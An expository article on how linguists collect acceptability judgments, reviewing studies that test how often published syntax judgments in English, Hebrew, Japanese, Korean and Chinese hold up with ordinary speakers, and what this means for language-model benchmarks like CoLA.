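# Expert binary labels and graded crowd ratings of sentence acceptability: reliability and the consequences for language benchmarks

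## What is an acceptability judgment?

An acceptability judgment is a speaker's report of how good or bad a sentence sounds in their language. Linguists have built much of modern syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences, on such reports. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, illustrate them with two questions:

- What did Betsy paint a picture of?
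- What was a picture of painted by Betsy?

English speakers who have never studied grammar accept "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" but balk at "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" The questions differ in where "what" comes from. In both, it belongs after "of" in the phrase "a picture of ___", but that phrase is the object of the verb in the first question and the subject in the second. Meaning can hardly explain the reaction, since both questions ask for the same information. Nor can the passive, since "A picture of a horse was painted by Betsy" is fine. A linguist who finds the same contrast with other nouns and verbs infers a restriction in English grammar, roughly that a speaker can't ask about part of a subject in this way. Schools don't teach that rule and few speakers could state it, so the reaction gives linguists access to knowledge that speakers have but can't describe.

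The two questions are nearly a minimal pair, linguists' term for two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not.

Researchers ask people to judge sentences mainly because recorded speech and text contain no sentences labeled as bad. A sentence type may be missing from even a very large collection because it is rare, and a sentence that does appear may be a slip that its own author would reject. Schütze and Sprouse, in their handbook chapter on the method, *Judgment Data*, regard judgments as the main way to tell possible from impossible sentences among those nobody has yet produced.

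### Acceptability and grammaticality

Acceptability is how good a sentence sounds to a speaker. It is a percept, like loudness or pain, so other people can't measure it directly, but the speaker can report it. A sentence is grammatical, by contrast, if the grammar of the language, as a theory describes it, generates that sentence. Speakers have no conscious access to their grammar, so they can't report grammaticality, and linguists have to infer it. Bross (2019), in *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics*, compares this to how psychologists infer intelligence from answers to test questions. A single question or sentence is never enough, because the response may have an irrelevant cause. For example, a speaker may rate a sentence low because they are tired or dislike sentences about dogs.

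The distinction between acceptability and grammaticality goes back to Noam Chomsky, who assigned acceptability to performance (what people do with language) and grammaticality to competence (what they know). Researchers still use the terms loosely. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, point out that "acceptability judgment task" and "grammaticality judgment task" are two names for the same technique.

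If the two properties always went together, the extra word would be pedantry. They don't. Take a sentence that Chomsky and a co-author published in 1963:

- The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt.

"The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt" sounds like word salad to most people, but it comes from applying an ordinary step twice. Adding a relative clause after "rat" in "The rat ate the malt" gives "The rat the cat killed ate the malt", and adding "the dog chased" after "cat" gives the full sentence. If a grammar allows this step once, there is no obvious reason for it to forbid the second, and most grammars generate the sentence. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) quotes the 1963 verdict that it is confusing and improbable but "perfectly grammatical". The sentence is usually said to sound bad because readers must hold three subjects in memory before they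 reach the first verb.

People also accept some sentences that are ungrammatical or have no coherent meaning. Linguists mark "The key to the cabinets are on the table" as ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key", yet people often accept it. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds like good English but has no coherent meaning. "More people have been to Russia than elephants have" compares a number of people with a number of elephants, but "I" doesn't provide a number to compare. *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier experiment in which the version with "I" averaged 3.58 on a scale from 1 to 5, above the midpoint of 3.

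Critics have long been suspicious of letting linguists call a bad-sounding sentence grammatical and blame memory for the badness, because it is unclear what could then count as evidence against the grammar. Chomsky replies that these critics confuse evidence with definition. He compares judgments to litmus paper, which gives evidence that a liquid is an acid but isn't how chemists define acids. The reply is fair, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from explaining away awkward data. Schütze (2019), in *The empirical base of linguistics*, a reissue of a 1996 book, adds the main safeguard, which is that anyone who blames a factor other than the grammar must show that it exists independently of language structure. Memory limits easily meet this condition, since they also affect memory for digits and shopping lists.

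### Stars and question marks

Linguists print their verdicts as small marks in front of the sentence. An asterisk, or star, means bad, and no mark means good. Fred Householder accepted both credit and blame for starting the practice around 1958. Question marks came to fill the space between. Authors seldom define the marks, but Andrews did in a 1990 study of Icelandic, which Schütze reports:

| Mark | Meaning |
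|---|---|
| ✓ | fully natural, nothing wrong with it |
| ? | passable, if a little unnatural |
| ?? | doubtful, but perhaps acceptable |
| ?* | a step below that, yet not beyond all hope |
| * | plainly unacceptable |
| ** | horrible |

The order of the marks is fairly standard, and readers generally take anything with a star to be worse than anything with question marks alone. The steps in between are less standard. Andrews gave 20 sentences to between 12 and 17 speakers, who unanimously gave the top mark to only three sentences and a plain star to none.

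A single question mark can also mean different things. It can mean that every speaker finds the sentence middling, or that half of them find it fine and half find it terrible. The first case calls for one grammar with a mild restriction, the second perhaps for two grammars. Some authors mark the second case with a percent sign. In a well-known paper on French, "?" marks one example as literary and another, on the next page, as marginal. Any survey or benchmark that later uses these marks as data will contain the same ambiguity.

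### Informal and formal methods

Traditionally, a linguist assigns these marks by thinking up a sentence, judging it by intuition, perhaps asking a few colleagues, and publishing the result. This is the informal method. The formal method is an experiment of the kind that psychologists run. The methods differ by degree on several scales, and a study can be high on one and low on another.

Informal and formal acceptability judgments differ most obviously in the number of speakers. Schütze and Sprouse put informal work at fewer than ten people and formal experiments at 20 or more. The two also differ in the number of items, meaning different sentences with the same structure. An article may print one or two examples on the understanding that the author tried others in private, while an experimenter writes eight or more versions so that no single odd word decides the outcome. Informal judges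 are usually linguists who know what the theory predicts, unlike the crowd in an experiment. The analysis ranges from an impression to a statistical test. Andrews's survey falls between the two kinds, with more than ten speakers, a six-step scale and only 20 sentences.

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study near the formal end. Its Romanian test set has about ten sentence pairs for each of 50 grammatical phenomena, split over five experiments. Between 50 and 56 native speakers judged each pair by choosing the more natural variant. The researchers recruited them among university students, and their median age was 20, so even this crowd isn't a cross-section of Romania.

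Instructions matter in principle because untrained people have their own ideas of what makes a sentence "good". They may mark down a sentence that ends in a preposition because they were taught to avoid it, or reject a sentence because it is false. Asking whether they understand the sentence doesn't help either, because people can understand ungrammatical sentences such as "What did he wanted?" Experimenters therefore often ask people to imagine a friend saying the sentence, and to report whether the friend would sound like a native speaker. It is less clear how much the wording of the instructions affects ratings. Cowart compared instructions of this kind with others that asked people to judge the sentences as part of a term paper, and found much the same pattern of ratings. Researchers have published little else on this, partly because most expect no effect.

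A formal design can also isolate a cause and measure its effect, which a star on a single sentence can't do. Suppose speakers rate the second Betsy question two points below the first. Part of that drop could come from the passive, which some people find clumsy anywhere. So the experimenter adds two statements, "Betsy painted a picture of a horse" and "A picture of a horse was painted by Betsy", and measures the drop there too. If the passive lowers ratings by half a point in statements and two points in questions, the supposed restriction has to account for the remaining point and a half.

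### Four ways to ask

In all the common tasks, speakers report their impression of a sentence, and with a couple of dozen participants the tasks tend to detect the same differences. However, they differ in what information they keep about those impressions.

In a yes/no task, the speaker sees one sentence and calls it acceptable or unacceptable. The task is quick, and the share of "yes" answers shows roughly how acceptable the sentence is. But speakers may draw the line in different places, and nobody knows whether a given speaker's line matches the theorist's line between grammatical and ungrammatical. Two sentences on the same side of a speaker's line also get the same answer, even if one is much worse.

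In a **Likert rating** task, the speaker rates one sentence at a time on a fixed scale, often 1 to 7. Researchers can then see how much sentences differ and where each one falls between terrible and perfect. Measuring differences this way assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which researchers can't check from the ratings alone. People also use the scale differently. Sample sentences for the two ends help, as do fillers, which are unrelated sentences that spread the answers over the scale and hide the experiment's purpose.

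In magnitude estimation, the speaker gets a reference sentence with a number attached, say 100, and rates other sentences in proportion, so that a sentence twice as good gets 200. Linguists borrowed the method from research on perception, hoping for finer measurements and real units, but that hope has mostly faded. In practice, people use a few round numbers. Sprouse found in 2011 that they can't judge one sentence to be, for instance, one and a half times as acceptable as another. One possible reason is that acceptability has no zero, since it is hard to say what a sentence with no acceptability would be. A comparison on German sentences the same year found that magnitude estimation was no more sensitive than Likert ratings and produced more scattered answers.

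**Forced choice.** The speaker sees two sentences and picks the better one. Of the four methods, this is the most sensitive for detecting a difference. Schütze and Sprouse cite estimates that it needs about a third as many speakers as magnitude estimation. Forced choice gives little information about the size of the difference, beyond the share of people who choose each sentence, and none about where the pair lies on the scale. In Popa and colleagues' Romanian data, the choices alone don't distinguish ungrammatical sentences from ones that merely sound less natural. Speakers chose the expected sentence 96 percent of the time when the other was ungrammatical, and 97.1 percent of the time in the 20 items where both were grammatical but one sounded more natural.

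### When two raters use the scale differently

Numerical ratings need adjusting before they are averaged, because people use the same scale differently. Two people might rate four sentences from 1 to 7 and rank them in the same order, even though rater A uses the whole scale and rater B never goes below 4. A 5 would then be a good mark from A but a poor one from B.

The standard remedy is the z-score. For each rater, take a rating $x$, subtract the mean $m$ of all that rater's ratings, and divide by their standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around the mean:

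$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

Rater A has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24; rater B has 5.5 and 1.12.

| Sentence | A's rating | A's z-score | B's rating | B's z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | 4 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.45 | 5 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.34 | 7 | 1.34 |

Z-scoring removes the disagreement, but whether it should depends on the cause. If B merely avoids low numbers, the z-score has removed noise, but if B really finds all four sentences tolerable, it has removed a fact about B's English. A z-score of 0 marks a rater's own average, not a border between good and bad sentences. The score also depends on what else the rater saw, since a middling sentence scores high among bad ones, so raters need comparable mixes of sentences. Schütze and Sprouse still recommend the transformation as routine for numerical ratings, and it is hard to see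 a reason against it for comparing sentence types within one experiment.

### Labels as answer keys

These questions, which for decades concerned linguists, now matter to people who build and test language models, programs that learn from text how probable a string of words is. To test a model's grammar, a researcher computes the probability of both sentences in a minimal pair, and the model gets credit if it gives the acceptable one the higher probability. In effect, the test is a forced choice with a program in place of the speaker. It suits models because the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences are directly comparable, whereas the probability of a single sentence also depends on its length and on how rare its words are. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, describe the method's spread from English to more than a hundred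 languages and call the label its weak point.

In other benchmarks, the model judges one sentence at a time. The best known is CoLA, a set of more than 10,000 example sentences that Warstadt and colleagues took from linguistics publications, using the original authors' marks as the correct answers wherever possible. CoLA has only two labels, so the compilers had to decide what to do with the fewer than 3 percent of examples marked as between good and bad. They left out those marked "?" and labelled those marked "??" or "*?" unacceptable. A sentence that would be "doubtful, but perhaps acceptable" in Andrews's key therefore counts as unacceptable, and a model that accepts it is scored as wrong.

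## How often do published English judgments hold up with ordinary speakers?

CoLA's labels come from linguists who mostly collected judgments informally. Critics have distrusted these informal methods since at least 1961, and by 2003 they were debating the methods' defenders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In a 2010 letter to the same journal, *Weak quantitative standards in linguistics research*, Gibson and Fedorenko complained that the usual evidence in syntax is the author's own judgment of one sentence or pair of sentences, perhaps with an informal poll of colleagues.

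A single odd word can then decide the outcome, as Schütze warned in 1996 and Thomas Wasow and Jennifer Arnold in 2005. Gibson and Fedorenko worried more about bias. A researcher who expects a contrast can dismiss a speaker who doesn't hear it as not quite native or as a speaker of another dialect. Colleagues who know the theory may rely on it when a sentence is hard to judge. Anyone may also pick up on the answer the questioner hopes for, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's cues.

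A star also doesn't show how large a contrast is. In *SNAP judgments*, Mahowald, Graff and colleagues (2016) ask whether readers should take it to mean that 51%, 90% or 100% of people prefer the unstarred sentence.

Gibson and Fedorenko's main example was a pair of questions:

- What did who buy?
- What did who buy where?

Syntacticians had reported that adding "where" makes the question sound better, and several theories built on this. When experimenters asked speakers who didn't know the hypothesis, they found no improvement. Gibson and Fedorenko say there are many such cases, including one in Gibson's own doctoral thesis.

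### The defence

Culicover and Jackendoff (2010), in a reply titled *Quantitative methods alone are not enough*, granted that theorists' judgments can be biased but also criticized the experiment. Its sentences began "Peter was trying to remember" and ended in "what who carried" or "what who carried when", and speakers found the two endings about equally bad. Culicover and Jackendoff wanted a third ending, "what who carried last week", which replaces "when" with an ordinary time phrase. They judged it worse than either of the others. If they are right, a third question word does make the sentence more acceptable.

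They are right about the control, since adding raters cannot replace a comparison that nobody ran. But their evidence for the missing contrast is two linguists' judgment of how a sentence sounds, and that kind of evidence is what is in dispute. They accept that a rating study might help.

Their larger objection was that demanding an experiment for every judgment would "cripple linguistic investigation", especially for languages whose speakers are hard to reach. They compared linguists' examples to visual illusions such as the duck-rabbit drawing, which convince people without a survey. Colin Phillips, in *Should we impeach armchair linguists?*, added that colleagues, conference audiences and reviewers already check an author's examples by trying them out, and that a bad example is unlikely to survive for long if anyone builds on it.

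Hardly anyone wants to test every judgment. In *unhappiness*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, Gibson (2010) quotes a correspondent who didn't want to waste time checking "go-goed-went". Mahowald and colleagues favor experiments, but agree that a large one may seem like overkill for learning that "Rat cat ate the" is worse than "The cat ate the rat".

So a lot depends on how many published judgments are wrong. The critics' examples can't settle that, because critics pick examples that fail.

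### A whole textbook

Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, avoided the problem of selection by testing all 469 distinct US English data points in David Adger's *Core Syntax*, a popular textbook from 2003. They collected judgments from 440 naive speakers, using magnitude estimation and yes/no answers. Under three kinds of statistical analysis, the results differed from the book in at most 2 percent of cases, or about nine data points, so at least 98 percent of the book's judgments hold up even if it is wrong in all of those cases.

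The textbook's judgments held up well, but textbooks are an easy test because they can use clear examples from decades of earlier work. Journal articles often have to base their arguments on newer and subtler examples.

### A random sample from a journal

*A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample* (Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida, 2013) is the fullest test of journal data. Earlier comparisons were small and used examples that the researchers had chosen themselves. Gibson and Fedorenko (2013), for instance, tested seven data points from three phenomena. Hand-picked examples can prove that some published judgments are wrong, but estimating how many are wrong requires a random sample.

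Sprouse and colleagues sampled from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal whose authors rely almost entirely on informal judgments. Between 2001 and 2010 it published 111 articles that were mainly about English syntax and reported no formal experiments. Undergraduate assistants with little training in linguistics made the first count of the examples, so that the researchers' own theories wouldn't influence which ones were included. The researchers then randomly drew sentences marked with a star or question mark and worked through them until they had 150 usable ones.

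The researchers paired each of these sentences with a better-sounding one. They took 119 of these partners from the articles and constructed the other 31 from the author's discussion. They then wrote more versions of each pair with different words until they had eight, for a total of 2,400 sentences. Except in six of the originally published pairs, the two sentences in a pair shared as much vocabulary as possible, so that an unusual word would affect both.

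The 936 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A third of them did magnitude estimation, a third gave Likert ratings from 1 to 7, and a third made forced choices. Each participant saw only a third of the pairs, to keep the surveys to about 100 sentences, so each sentence type received about 104 responses in each task.

The researchers measured the **convergence rate**, the share of published judgments that a formal experiment reproduces by a stated criterion. In the analysis they trust most, which uses a forced-choice task and a statistical model described below, 140 of 148 pairs (95 percent) matched the linguists' reports. These figures come from the published version. The manuscript has 149 pairs because the researchers had found one duplicate among the original 150.

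Sprouse and colleagues give their published estimate of 95 percent a margin of error of 5.3 to 5.8 points (5.3 to 5.6 in the manuscript). This margin is probably too wide, since adding 5.8 points to 95 percent gives more than 100 percent. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for 140 successes out of 148 runs from about 90 to 97 percent.

The study's costs also bear on Culicover and Jackendoff's objection. Each participant earned $2.50, so payments for the forced-choice experiment came to $780, or a little over $5 per pair. That excludes the marketplace's fees and the much larger job of writing the sentences. Still, cost is no longer a good reason to avoid such experiments in English. The objection remains fair for languages with few speakers online, and most Mechanical Turk workers at the time lived in the United States or India.

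### Why the rate runs from 85 to 99 percent

The researchers analyzed each task in five ways, which gave 15 convergence rates. The manuscript reports them as follows, in percent, counting borderline results as failures:

| Task | Right direction | One-tailed test | Two-tailed test | Mixed model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 99 | 93 | 92 | 85 | 89 |
| Likert rating | 97 | 93 | 93 | 87 | 89 |
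| Forced choice | 97 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 94 |

The published mixed-model rates are almost the same, at 86, 88 and 95 percent.

"Right direction" is the easiest criterion to meet. A pair passes if the supposedly better sentence has the higher average rating or gets more than half of the choices, however small the lead. A pair that speakers find equally acceptable would pass about half the time by chance.

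A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. If this would happen less than 5 percent of the time, researchers call the gap significant. A one-tailed test checks only for a gap in the predicted direction, while a two-tailed test checks both directions. The two-tailed test therefore needs a larger gap to reach significance, but it can also detect that speakers prefer the starred sentence.

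A mixed model also allows for variation among the eight versions of a pair. If most of a gap comes from two or three versions, it may be significant in a simpler test but is less likely to be in a mixed model, because the choice of words could explain it. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and here a pair passed if the ratio was above 3. Both methods usually yield fewer significant differences than the simpler tests. It isn't clear whether they remove false positives or miss real contrasts. Sprouse and colleagues doubt that their experiments needed to allow for variation in wording, since they wrote the versions carefully instead of drawing them at random.

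The task matters because forced choice detects small differences best. It has people compare the two sentences of a pair directly. In a rating task, they rate the two at separate points in a survey of 106 sentences, and random variation in either rating makes a difference between the averages harder to detect.

Most of the pairs that failed the stricter tests still differed in the direction linguists predicted. Under the least favorable combination, magnitude estimation with a mixed model, 22 of the manuscript's 149 pairs failed. In 20 of them, the supposedly better sentence had the higher average rating, but the difference was not significant. Speakers significantly preferred the "bad" sentence in only two. The drop from 95 to 85 percent therefore mostly reflects how many small contrasts the experiment can detect, rather than how often ordinary speakers contradict linguists.

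Sprouse and colleagues prefer forced choice with a mixed model because linguists also usually compare similar sentences, and because the task is the most sensitive. The mixed model is stricter, but in this task 141 of the manuscript's pairs still passed, one more than with the one-tailed test. These are good reasons to use it for testing whether a contrast exists at all. The 86 and 88 percent figures are more useful for judging whether the contrast is large enough to show up in ordinary ratings.

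An earlier round of testing also gave 95 percent. The researchers first used magnitude estimation with about half as many speakers, then retested only the judgments that had failed, using forced choice. This is weaker support than it looks, because the retest could only raise the rate.

### What the sample left out

The 95 percent applies to standard acceptability judgments, in which a speaker needs only to read a sentence and react. By the researchers' estimate, these make up less than half of the English data in the journal:

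| Type of judgment | Estimated number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Standard acceptability | 1,743 | 48% |
| Interpretation, such as whether a sentence is ambiguous | 854 | 23% |
| Coreference, such as whether "her" can mean Mary in "Mary likes her" | 540 | 15% |
| Constructions that allow only a few words | 422 | 12% |
| Judgments that depend on stress or intonation | 76 | 2% |

The other kinds are harder to test. For example, people may need training to notice a second meaning, and a construction that works with only three verbs doesn't allow eight different versions. The study doesn't show whether agreement would be better or worse for these kinds.

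Every sentence drawn for the sample also carried a star or question mark, so a contrast could not enter the sample if a linguist had overlooked it and printed both sentences as equally good. The study can therefore show where linguists reported contrasts that crowds don't perceive, but not where they missed contrasts that crowds would. The study mainly compares pairs of sentences, and agreement is a little lower when researchers use the same data to classify single sentences as good or bad.

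Mahowald and colleagues point out that published judgments may be better than the ones linguists make while they work, because authors publish what they have come to believe. If Phillips is right that colleagues weed out errors, old examples should also do better than new ones. The difference between 98 percent for the textbook and 95 percent for the journal is consistent with this, but the textbook author may simply have chosen easy examples, and the two studies used different tasks. Sprouse and colleagues suggest a better test, separating the journal's new examples from those it repeats from earlier work.

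### A hundred more contrasts

Mahowald and colleagues searched the same articles and found 814 contrasts between a better and a worse English sentence. They excluded 41 that the 2013 study had already tested, sampled 101 of the rest, and later dropped one that they had constructed incorrectly. Each of the remaining 100 had up to twelve sentence pairs, including the original from the article. Students in a psycholinguistics class wrote most of the others, and two of the researchers checked them.

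In the rating experiment, 224 people each rated 606 sentences from 1 to 7. All 100 contrasts went in the published direction, 92 of them significantly. In the forced-choice experiment, which had 201 people, 94 contrasts went in the published direction, 92 of them significantly, and six went the other way, two of them significantly. Eighty-nine contrasts were significant in the published direction in both experiments, and 95 were in at least one.

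The method slightly favors the linguists, because the researchers used the published judgments to decide whose answers to count. They excluded people who rated the "bad" sentences higher on average than the "good" ones, or who chose the "good" sentence less than 60 percent of the time. The researchers assumed these people were clicking at random, which is probably right. In the rating experiment, the rule removed only five people, so it can't have changed those results much.

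The sizes of the contrasts are more informative than the pass rate. To measure size in the ratings, Mahowald and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average ratings of the good and bad sentences, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings:

$$d = \frac{m_{\text{good}} - m_{\text{bad}}}{s}$$

By convention, a $d$ above 0.8 is large, one from 0.5 to 0.8 is medium, and one from 0.2 to 0.5 is small. Of the 100 contrasts, 66 were large, 15 were medium, 12 were small, and seven were below 0.2. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the good sentence is higher than a random rating of the bad one only about 56 percent of the time when $d$ is 0.2, and about 71 percent of the time when it is 0.8.

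The forced-choice results show the same spread. Speakers chose the sentence favored by the published judgment more than 90 percent of the time in 52 contrasts, and more than 75 percent of the time in 81. The contrasts range continuously in size from no difference to a very large one, with no jump that would mark a border between "marginal" and "ungrammatical". Yet many of the articles treat each contrast as simply one between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

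This spread helps explain why any single convergence rate depends on the experiment. A very large study would find a significant difference between almost any two sentence types, while a small one would miss weak contrasts. Mahowald and colleagues estimate that their rating experiment had a 96 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 on the z-score scale, but only a 63 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2. A contrast that failed may therefore still be real, though too small to support much of a theory.

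The result also counts against the critics' more alarming claims. If bias regularly led linguists to report contrasts that don't exist, the ratings would have reversed about half of those contrasts, but they reversed none of the 100.

### Is 5 percent a lot?

The two teams got broadly similar results but drew different conclusions from them. Sprouse and colleagues note that experimental psychologists accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive when they use the usual significance threshold. They consider 5 percent a reasonable starting point for syntax, though they don't say syntacticians should settle for it.

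The 5 percent in syntax is the share of published contrasts that an experiment failed to reproduce. It can't be compared with psychology's significance threshold, which is the chance of a positive result when there is no real effect. The comparable number for psychology is the share of its positive findings that are false, and that depends on how many of the tested ideas were true to begin with.

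Suppose psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect 80 percent of true effects, and their significance threshold lets 5 percent of false ideas pass by chance. They get 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their findings are wrong. If 900 of the ideas are true, they get 720 correct findings and five false ones with the same threshold, so under 1 percent are wrong.

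Mahowald and colleagues give a different reason for rejecting the comparison. Psychologists test each effect and report the result, so readers can see which findings are shaky. With informal judgments, readers learn at most that about 5 percent of the examples in the journal are doubtful, but not which ones. This is their best argument, and it would still be a good one if the rate were 2 percent.

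The average article has about 33 English examples, so if 5 percent are doubtful and these are evenly spread, each article contains 1.64 of them on average. In an earlier manuscript, Mahowald and colleagues called these judgments "erroneous" and the 5 percent rate unacceptable. In the published version, they call the judgments "questionable" and say that the rate could be lower.

The evidence supports a lower count than that. The 33 appears to come from dividing all 3,635 English data points by the 111 articles, but the 5 percent rate applies only to the 1,743 standard judgments, or about 16 per article. That lowers the expected number of doubtful contrasts to 0.8 per article. The rate is also a share of pairs, so if each pair uses two data points, the number falls to about 0.4. On these figures, between a third and a little over half of the articles would contain a doubtful contrast of the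 kind that Sprouse and colleagues tested. The other kinds of judgment would add more, but nobody knows how many.

The doubtful examples are probably not spread evenly across articles either. An article often uses several examples of one construction, and if one fails, the others may too. Of the eleven contrasts that failed to reach significance in at least one of Mahowald and colleagues' experiments, four come from two articles. If failures cluster, they affect fewer articles than they would if spread evenly, but each affected article has more of them.

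How much harm a wrong judgment does depends on its role in the argument. Phillips told Sprouse and colleagues that one of their reversed results, on an example from his 2003 article, would help his main analysis if it were right. Another article might depend on a single contrast. Neither the significance threshold nor an average per article distinguishes these cases, so the size of each contrast and its importance to the author's argument are more useful than a tolerable error rate for the whole field.

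### Why agreement can't show which method is better

The 95 percent figure measures agreement between linguists and the crowd, so it doesn't establish how often the linguists are right. When a linguist and an experiment agree on a contrast, they may both be right, or the same irrelevant feature of the sentences may have misled everyone. When they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. Sprouse and colleagues note that this limits every simple comparison of the two methods, however large.

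People get around the limit by assuming how reliable each method is. If experiments are always right, linguists reported contrasts that don't exist in the eight pairs that failed in the preferred analysis. If linguists are always right, the experiment missed eight real contrasts. If each method is sometimes wrong, the eight pairs are a mixture of both kinds of error.

Finding out why linguists and crowds disagree would take a new experiment for each suspected cause. Gibson and Fedorenko suspect that knowing the theory biases linguists. Frederick Newmeyer suggested in 1983 that training may instead help linguists disregard an implausible meaning or rare word that might mislead a crowd. A researcher could test these ideas by giving the same sentences to people with different amounts of training in syntax and seeing whether their judgments differ. In 2013, Sprouse and colleagues knew of no such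 follow-up on any contrast, whether or not the methods had agreed on it.

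## Do the results carry over to other languages?

Phillips's defense of informal judgments relies on colleagues who try out an author's examples and object to the bad ones. Many linguists can do this for English, including many who learned it as a second language. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, suspect that examples from other languages are checked much less. Few people at a typical conference speak Hebrew or Japanese. A journal editor may not find a native speaker who is also an expert on the topic to review a paper, and many dissertations and book chapters never go through journal review. After publication, researchers who don't speak the language can't tell which examples to ignore.

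Linzen and Oseki give the example of a Hebrew contrast in adjective order. Ur Shlonsky reported that speakers accept "cow Swiss brown" but not "cow brown Swiss". Tal Siloni challenged this in a footnote in 2001, but Shlonsky's analysis remained influential, and a 2006 paper on Welsh cited the contrast without mentioning the dispute. When Linzen and Oseki asked 76 Hebrew speakers to rate the two orders on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 6.35 and 6.06, and the difference was not significant.

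### Doubtful contrasts in Hebrew and Japanese

Linzen and Oseki, native speakers of Hebrew and Japanese, picked 14 published contrasts in each language that they found questionable, and added four obvious contrasts per language as controls. They avoided a random sample because it would include many contrasts that no critic doubts, such as "The bear snuffled" against "The bear snuffleds" from Adger's textbook, and these raise the convergence rate.

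The raters were 76 Hebrew speakers and 98 Japanese speakers who volunteered through Facebook. They had grown up in Israel or Japan with parents who spoke the language. Each rater scored one version of each sentence from 1 to 7. A contrast passed if the supposedly better sentence scored significantly higher in a two-tailed test.

All eight controls passed easily. Seven of the 14 questionable Hebrew contrasts passed, as did ten of the 14 Japanese ones. Speakers significantly preferred the starred sentence in two of the Hebrew failures, and the other nine failures across the two languages showed no significant difference. In one Hebrew failure, Omer Preminger had starred a sentence that translates as "Dan handed the envelope", which doesn't mention a recipient. Speakers rated it 6.74, against 6.86 for the version with "to the supervisor".

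Eleven of the 28 questionable contrasts failed, or 39 percent, but this is not the failure rate for Hebrew and Japanese linguistics as a whole. Linzen and Oseki estimate that the literature contains dozens of unquestioned contrasts for each questionable one. If there are 24 for each, and they all hold up, then one contrast in 25 is questionable and the overall failure rate is about 1.6 percent. The rate would be higher if some of the unquestioned contrasts are also wrong, which the experiment could not detect.

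Linzen and Oseki conclude that linguists who speak a language can spot its weak examples, so experiments are needed only when linguists disagree. They propose an online database where speakers could comment and vote on published judgments. The failures show that a skeptical native speaker would have caught some bad examples before publication. It is less clear how well the two linguists told good examples from bad ones, because their controls were all obvious contrasts. They didn't test subtle contrasts that they thought were correct, and those might have failed just as often.

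The Japanese results also offer slight evidence that reviewers who speak the language may help filter out bad contrasts. Four of the 14 Japanese contrasts came from journals that specialize in East Asian linguistics, where reviewers are more likely to speak Japanese, and all four passed. The four contrasts that failed came from books and general journals. But if the failures had been distributed at random, there would still have been about a one in five chance that none came from the specialist journals.

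### Random samples in Korean and Chinese

Estimating how often published judgments fail requires a representative sample, which Korean researchers had already begun to collect. Song, Choe and Oh (2014), in *FAQ*, asked 138 people to judge about a thousand sentences from two volumes of a linguistics journal, and their responses matched the linguists' judgments for 84.75 percent of the sentence pairs. Song, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Degree of Convergence between Informal and Formal Acceptability Judgments*, then drew 287 pairs at random from 24 years of *Studies in Generative Grammar*, a Korean syntax journal, and had 328 participants rate them on a five-point scale. The linguists' judgments held for 88 percent of the pairs under a one-tailed test and for 83 percent under a test that also took the size of the difference into account.

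For Mandarin, Chen, Xu and Xie (2020), in *Assessing introspective linguistic judgments quantitatively*, tested sentence pairs from a widely used textbook, *The Syntax of Chinese*, with 148 native speakers. Hu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Replicability of Grammaticality Judgments in Chinese Journal Articles*, report that 89.2 percent of the 158 pairs passed when speakers rated the sentences. Chen and colleagues retested the 17 failed pairs by forced choice, and 12 passed, which raised the pass rate to 96.8 percent and left five pairs in doubt.

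Hu's team published the full results of the larger study of journal articles in *Bilingual influences and sources of variability in acceptability judgments* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025). They took 68 articles on Chinese syntax from ten journals and randomly drew up to six bad sentences from each. They dropped sentences that were bad only under a particular interpretation, focus or intonation, which left 337. The articles contained a better partner for 247 of these, and the researchers wrote the other 90.

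After exclusions, 187 people from Beijing and 191 from Guangzhou rated the sentences from 1 to 7. The convergence rate was 85.8 percent in Beijing and 86.4 percent in Guangzhou. New participants then judged the 60 pairs that had failed in at least one city, using forced choice. Twenty-seven pairs failed again in at least one city, which made the final convergence rate 92 percent. The 2022 presentation of the same study reported 24 failures and a final rate of 93 percent.

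As with the textbook, the retest could only raise the rate. But a pair had to pass in both cities to count as a success, which is stricter than the usual criterion.

### Why Chinese pairs failed

Hu and colleagues sorted the 27 remaining pairs by likely cause. They judged that 16 were real problems that might undermine the original author's theory, eight had flawed wording or lacked a context, and three should never have been in the experiment, including one with a typo. They sorted the pairs themselves after seeing the results, so the counts are informed opinions.

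One of the 16 real problems involves *cónglái*, a word roughly like "ever" that normally needs a negative word nearby. An article claimed that the verb "prevent" is negative enough to meet this requirement. By that account, "Ancient China *cónglái* prevented population movement" is good, and adding "not" makes it bad. Speakers strongly disagreed. *Replicating Acceptability Judgments from Syntax Papers in Chinese* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an early report on the Beijing group, gives average ratings of 2.7 for the supposedly good sentence and 5.1 for the supposedly bad one. A larger sample would be very unlikely to reverse this difference.

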